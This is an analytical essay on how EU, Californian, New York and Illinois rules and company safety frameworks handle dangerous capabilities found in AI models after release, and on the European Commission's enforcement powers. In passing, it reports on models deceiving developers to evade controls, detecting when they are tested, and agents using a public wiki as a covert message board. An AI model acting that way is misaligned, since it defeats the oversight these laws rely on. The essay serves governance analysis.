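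The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The duty lasts until the company retires the model or releases a more capable one. The stated reason, similar to the Code's, is that a material change may undermine the case for accepting the risks.

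Both frameworks deal well with changes the developer makes. Neither has a clear trigger for the harness built in Tallinn, because the customer changes the model's surroundings and the developer deploys nothing. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could still reassess the model, and as signatories to the Code they may have to.

### How much the policies commit anyone to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the 12 published policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria, scored each company on every one, and supported each score with quotations from the company's policy and an explanation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

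The researchers expected a policy to allow for later enhancements in two ways. Thresholds should include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Developers should also keep checking their safeguards, since better scaffolding or new methods of attack can make them inadequate even if the model has not changed. Companies scored poorly on the parts of the evaluation that cover these demands, with a median of 17 per cent for risk analysis, which includes thresholds, and 21 per cent for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring. Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had previously identified.

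Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the strongest commitment made by any competitor on each criterion would score 54 per cent overall but only 39 per cent for risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their scores substantially by copying competitors, although no company has strong commitments on thresholds and margins.

These scores rate written policies, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their benchmark is demanding for a young industry. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for the policy it replaced in February 2026, so it does not assess Risk Reports. The most important finding for the state laws is that many policies promise important actions only "as appropriate", or say that the company "may consider" them. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken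 such a promise.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the AI Act. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

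According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The sixth is revisiting and updating the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". A company with no such criteria could argue that the word "any" lets it leave them out. The criteria also apply to the framework, which is the company's general procedure, rather than to its assessment of a particular model. A developer could therefore review its framework every year, as the law requires, without reassessing the models it has already released.

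The law requires a developer to publish new information about a model only when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. By the day of release, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not define a substantial modification, but the developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a change is large enough. One company might count a new tool as a substantial modification while another might not, and both would comply if they followed their own published methods.

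A discovery about an unchanged model therefore triggers nothing under SB 53 itself. It can still have legal consequences in three ways:

- A large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to reassess a model when outsiders bring out a much greater ability, breaking that promise is a violation.
- The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that repeated an old claim of safety after learning that it was wrong would have difficulty using the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
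- Employees who work on these risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. This is the closest the law comes to requiring reassessment at set intervals, and it does not cover customers' use of the models.

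SB 53 sets firmer deadlines for incidents, requiring a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of such an incident is narrow. Suppose criminals use the Tallinn harness to shut down waterworks, directing the model themselves and causing $200 million of damage but no injuries. The Code would require a signatory to make a first report within two days, but SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the damage is too small and people directed the attack.

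In one kind of incident, which requires no injury or damage, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Unlike a newly discovered capability, a newly discovered propensity can therefore start the 15-day period by itself.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law but was amended to resemble it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower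 protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's wording on the criteria for revisiting a framework and on substantially modified models, so it leaves the same gap for capabilities discovered after release. Unlike California's law, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which makes an empty answer harder to defend. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with a limit of $1 million for any violation in California.

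Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in New York and renew it whenever the information in it changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but has no section on what its models can do, so the duty to renew it does not cover newly discovered capabilities. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the statements and incident reports. The department has broad powers to make rules and may be able to use them to ask for clearer criteria.

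According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's approval memorandum described an agreement that covered incidents with models that other firms have changed. A developer reporting such an incident could explain the limits of what it knew. The amended section on incident reports does not contain this provision. The provision would have been sensible, because a developer that can admit what it doesn't know has less reason to delay its report.

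Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in 2026, requires large developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor may read the unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on its premises and without note-taking.

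The audit report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

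How useful an audit is for capabilities discovered after release depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the developer has promised to reassess a model whenever a public harness raises its score past a stated level, the auditor can look for such cases and check what the company did. The auditor has little to check if the developer has promised only to revisit its assessments "as appropriate". The law requires only an audit of compliance, so the auditor need not test the model or decide whether an old assessment is still correct.

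### One comparison

The table sets the three laws beside Anthropic's policy and the Code of Practice.

| Rule | The developer changes the model | Somebody finds a new ability in an unchanged model | An incident occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable | Next Risk Report, due every three to six months | No separate trigger |
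| California, SB 53 | Published summary by the day of release, if the developer counts the change as substantial | Nothing, unless the developer's framework requires it | Report within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in California, with a yearly audit of compliance | Report within 72 hours |
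| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment before the change reaches the market | Updated assessment within a "reasonable" time, if the discovery materially undermines the old one | First report within two to 15 days |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their definitions of an incident are much narrower than the Code's, so New York's 72-hour deadline often won't apply to events that the Code gives a provider five days to report.

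### Whether lighter rules are enough

California chose light rules deliberately. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts whose report shaped its successor, SB 53. An analysis for the California Legislature calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics still thought the bill's requirements might be unduly burdensome and hold back innovation.

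Anthropic's history supports the case for leaving the details to developers. The company set itself a three-month deadline and found that the deadline made its testing worse. It also wrote fixed numbers into its methods and removed them a year later, because new research can make specific methods outdated. A legislature that had put the same numbers into a statute in 2023 would have needed another vote to remove them. A law requiring reassessment after new discoveries would also have to define which discoveries count, because people find new uses for these models every day and few justify a new assessment.

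Once a developer publishes its framework, employees, journalists and competitors can check whether the developer follows it, and SB 53 lets the attorney general sue if it doesn't. This approach could work reasonably well if the framework clearly states what triggers a reassessment.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid specific commitments to reassess their models. A company can be fined for taking 40 days to reassess a model after a credible discovery if it promised to do so within 30, but not if it promised nothing specific. Developers may also change their frameworks at any time, provided that they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so a company could remove an inconvenient trigger before explaining why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened commitments without clear justification, and they consider it legally unclear what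 would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The fines are also small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face them.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes discoveries about smaller models. If somebody finds a harness that makes such a model dangerous, the discovery creates no duties for its developer under these laws. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the state's law excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change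 them.

The states could close the main gap without setting any technical standard if they required each framework to specify which findings after release would reopen a model's assessment, and how soon. The Code similarly requires signatories to state the conditions under which their justification would fail. Developers would still choose the conditions, but an auditor in Illinois would have something definite to check, and the public could see if a developer had promised nothing.

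## What the Commission can require and what it has done since August 2026

California can fine a developer that breaks its own published promises, but the European Commission has much broader powers over providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from a provider, test its model, have the model removed from the EU market and fine the provider. It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers to make a provider reopen a risk assessment.

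In the invented case of the waterworks harness, the Tallinn firm told the provider about its harness on 1 June 2026, and the provider retested its model within days. Suppose instead that the provider thanked the firm and did nothing, and that it is now October.

### Who can bring a discovery to the Commission

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, downstream providers such as the Tallinn firm have a right to lodge a complaint, and the AI Office may also monitor providers on its own initiative, including by checking whether they follow the Code. The Office opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the firm to identify itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged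 breach.

The complaint has to allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55, so reporting a surprising new ability is not enough by itself. The firm's best evidence would be its message of 1 June and the provider's four months of inaction. If the complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission could not close them without hearing the firm's views.

The water company that uses the assistant is a deployer, so it cannot use this channel. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. A third tool lets people with inside knowledge, such as a provider's engineers and contractors, report anonymously. The water company is the first to see what the model does, but it cannot file a formal complaint about the model. It could write to the Office informally or ask the Tallinn firm to complain.

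The scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" without alleging a breach. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert on the second ground could lead the Commission to designate the model. An alert is therefore the best formal route for raising a newly discovered capability in itself, and it can concern a model below the computation threshold.

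The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission, including Bengio and Samwald, who helped to write the Code. An alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)), which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. This protects providers from an alert based on only one expert's view, but persuading 31 people, most of whom have other jobs, could take time. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers once it has informed the AI Board, but it is not required to.

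### Asking for documents

The Commission can request information far more easily than it can use its other powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may ask for the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, without having to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

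In October the Commission could therefore ask the Californian provider for the June correspondence, every cyber test since, and its reasons for leaving the Model Report unchanged. It wouldn't have to wait for a new report, which partly answers the worry that a decision not to reassess leaves no trace.

But a request for information can only obtain what the provider already has. A provider that never tried the harness can truthfully reply that it has no results, and a duty to "supply" information probably does not require it to run three weeks of new tests. The Commission could still use that reply as evidence of a breach and as grounds for running its own tests on the model.

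### Testing the model itself

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a provider is complying, if the information it obtained by request is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. In both cases it must consult the AI Board first. If the harness worked on a smaller model, the Commission would have to designate the model first or find a compliance question to investigate.

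A separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand access through an API and access to the source code, the parameters and the computers that host the model. It may also inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running, and ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

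This access is better than most outside testers get, and it addresses several of the problems described earlier. With the parameters, evaluators could fine-tune the model to stop refusing and find out whether its refusals hide an ability. With access to internal calculations, they could look for signs that the model detects when it is being tested. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluation, which stops the provider from learning the test questions and training on them. It can set a minimum connection speed too, since a slow API could make tests of 50 million tokens impractical.

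The regulation does not expressly require the provider to hand over its best harness or explain which settings produce the model's best performance. It prohibits constraints that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation, and the Commission could ask for the settings in an information request. The Commission would be wise to ask, because an evaluator with full access to the parameters could still miss settings like those that raised OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

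Independent experts may do the testing for the Commission. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, since evaluators gain much of their experience by working with providers and a strict exclusion would be hard to manage. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel directly or choose experts from a standing list. The provider may object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

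### The obligation missing from Article 93

If the evaluation finds problems, the Commission can issue orders to the provider under Article 93. The law calls these orders "requests", but a provider that does not comply can be fined. The first paragraph, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, allows three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". Under point (a), the Commission may ask a provider to take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53, which contains the duties on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative.

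Point (a) of Article 93(1) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate a model and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission can order a provider to complete its technical documentation or appoint a representative, but Article 93 gives it no express power to order a new risk assessment. The page shows the law as of 27 July 2026, including the Digital Omnibus, and marks no amendment to Article 93.

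| What the Commission wants | Provision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy or a representative in the EU | Article 93(1)(a) | Necessary and appropriate |
| A new assessment of systemic risk | No express power | – |
| New safeguards | Article 93(1)(b) | Necessary and appropriate, and the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
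| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | Necessary and appropriate |
| Safeguards that the provider offers in a dialogue | Article 93(3) | The Commission accepts the offer and makes it binding |

Summaries of the law tend not to mention this. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first of the three measures as making a provider comply with its obligations, but does not say that the measure covers only some of them. The Act does not explain why the others are left out. This may be a drafting error, or the legislators may have wanted the Commission to produce its own evidence before interfering with a provider's safety decisions, which would explain why point (b) depends on an evaluation.

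One of two good arguments for reading the article more widely comes from a recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), which states that "compliance with the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for appropriate measures and makes no exception for Article 55. But a recital cannot add a power that the article leaves out, for the reason the Court of Justice gave in *Nilsson*.

The other argument is that a regulator that may remove a model from the market should also be able to take a milder measure. The Commission could restrict the model under point (c) and promise to lift the restriction once the provider finishes a new assessment. Proportionality supports this approach. A provider might reply that the Commission was using point (c) to avoid the evaluation that point (b) requires, and no court has yet ruled on this. In the invented case, the tactic would probably work anyway, because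 a provider losing European sales would have little interest in a long argument about which point applies.

The Commission could also get a new assessment by agreement. If the provider offers safeguards during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The two sides could include new tests in the agreement. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often change their conduct to end an investigation without a finding against them.

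### What a recall can reach

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system stops it from reaching new customers, while recalling it takes it back from existing ones or disables it. Both are technically simple for a model on the provider's own servers, because the provider can block access for European accounts. Every product built on the model then stops working, including the Tallinn firm's assistant. This would also cut off water companies that use the assistant harmlessly, so restricting the model will often be better. For example, the provider might block security work for customers it has not vetted, or switch off one tool.

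The Commission can order a recall only from the EU market. An attacker outside the EU could keep using the model against European waterworks unless the provider also restricted it there.

A recall achieves much less with a downloadable model. The provider can remove the official copy, stop supporting the model and ask customers to delete their copies. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, which might help if the danger came from careless use, but anyone who wanted the model for an attack would keep it.

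### Fines and emergency measures

Fines are the clearest way to enforce Article 55. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions, with no exception for Article 55. It may also fine a provider for failing to answer a request, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a measure under Article 93.

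The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. These sums are large enough to influence whether a provider spends three weeks on tests it would rather avoid.

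The word "negligently" matters for capabilities discovered after release because a provider has fewer duties under the Code if it avoids looking for them. If it understaffs its monitoring and misses what a competent team would have found, the Commission can argue that it negligently failed to assess its risks under Article 55.

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act. If the conduct is continuing, as a failure to reassess usually would be, the five years start when it ends. A new request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

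The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks convincing at first sight. An ability to shut down waterworks, combined with four months of inaction, could well qualify. However, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Act did not give the Commission sufficient authority to create this power for itself in a procedural law.

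Under the same regulation, the Commission may reopen closed proceedings if a model's systemic risks change significantly, or if the original decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The second ground avoids the problem in the Code's exception for models that "have not changed". If a researcher shows that an unchanged model could always do more than its provider reported, the original information was incomplete, and the Commission can reopen the case.

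### Models that have until August 2027

The duties of model providers started to apply on 2 August 2025 (Steptoe), but providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Suppose one model went on sale in the EU on 1 July 2025 and a rival on 1 September 2025. If someone finds the same dangerous ability in both in November 2026, the rival's provider has to assess it under Article 55 immediately, while the first model's provider has nine more months.

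The first provider could also claim the later date for newer versions from the same pre-training run, and outsiders usually cannot tell which run a version comes from. The Commission can ask the provider, and it would be sensible to do so early for any model involved in an incident.

Until August 2027 the Commission can hardly fine a provider for leaving an older model's risks unassessed. It might argue that it could still restrict such a model if the danger were serious enough, because point (c) of Article 93(1) does not mention an infringement, but nobody has tested that argument.

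### The first requests for information

Before its powers took effect, the Commission played down the change. It said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first tool of choice was "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it might use formal powers if these were not enough. It also prepared for technical work. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser and the scientific panel had held its first meeting.

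The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the start, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A legal update on Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is almost certainly right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* dates that post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

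One set of requests concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how providers protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The last two subjects are directly relevant to capabilities discovered after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.

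Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a provider need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems under the Office's supervision. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and it requires the provider to reply. In practice, the Commission seems to give providers another chance to reply, since Euractiv reports that they risk a fine for silence only after the Commission has repeated its request.

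It is uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In September, the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request. By November, Virkkunen was describing requests to all the main AI companies.

### From a warning about recalls to new questions

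On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the news agency AFP). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls in connection with particular incidents, but thinks a recall unlikely. Regnier's statement described Article 93 accurately but was not an order, and the Commission has not named a model that it might recall.

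OpenAI had by then filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen also notes that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The Commission has not described this testing as an evaluation under Article 92.

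The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and about whether people can still monitor newer models. A few days later Virkkunen spoke about enforcement at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers those incidents.

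The agents were in training or under test, so a provider could argue that the incidents did not come from a model on the market. The Commission has a strong reply if the model was already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, and Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development. Its position is weaker if the provider has not released the model and may never do so.

At a meeting with Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the Office was analysing the replies. She added that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions three days earlier. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices.

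According to a spokesperson, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Of everything the Commission has made public, this request comes closest to enforcing a duty to reassess. The Commission was asking whether the providers drew conclusions from events after their original assessments, and it asked under Article 91, where the missing reference to Article 55 does not matter.

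Virkkunen said in Lisbon that formal investigations were possible. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. It may have started an evaluation without announcing it, and four months is a short time for this kind of work. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms in August 2023, but that its early cases produced no fines in the first year.

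### Whose definitions the Office relies on

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces the law against definitions it has little power over. Providers largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra can do. This is cautious, since the model might have been able to do the tasks it refused, and OpenAI disclosed it. But if a model completes 20 of 50 tasks and refuses 15, a provider that counts refusals as successes would report 70 per cent, while one that doesn't would report 40. The Office could misjudge both if it compared the figures.

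She proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which providers make such judgements. A decision not to reopen an assessment would be an obvious entry. Each provider would state what it decided at each point and why, which would make information requests more precise. The list would not show the Office which decisions were wrong, and she does not claim that it would.

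In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three policy organisations, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories make the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

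The Commission says it has the powers it needs. Regnier said the Act was no longer just "a set of rules on paper", and Virkkunen has repeatedly said the Commission will take all necessary steps. The law largely supports the Commission's view. Under Article 92, the Office can choose its own tests and harness when it evaluates a model. It has to show serious concern about a systemic risk, but this requirement does not depend on the tier the provider set in its Framework. The critics' description fits the requests for information, which depend on what providers record and how they define it. So far those requests are the only formal power the Commission is publicly known to have used.

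The Office also does not always know where to use its legal powers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen admitted in Lisbon that the Office had no complete picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Christoph adds that the unit supervising the most advanced models is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to test them. He cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030.

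Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Such a team could see test results and failed experiments before anyone wrote them up, and would depend less on what a provider chose to report. Article 92 probably does not allow permanent teams, because access has to serve a particular evaluation and the Commission has to set a time limit. The EU would need the provider's agreement or a new law. Agreement is conceivable, since Anthropic has already committed to embedded outside evaluators. But a team in California would still not see what the Tallinn firm's customers had found.

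If the answers to the November questions show that OpenAI or Anthropic left its risk assessments unchanged after the incidents, the Commission will have to choose between starting proceedings for a fine, restricting a model, and testing it under Article 92. Testing would take the most skilled staff, but it would give the Office its first results that did not come from a provider.
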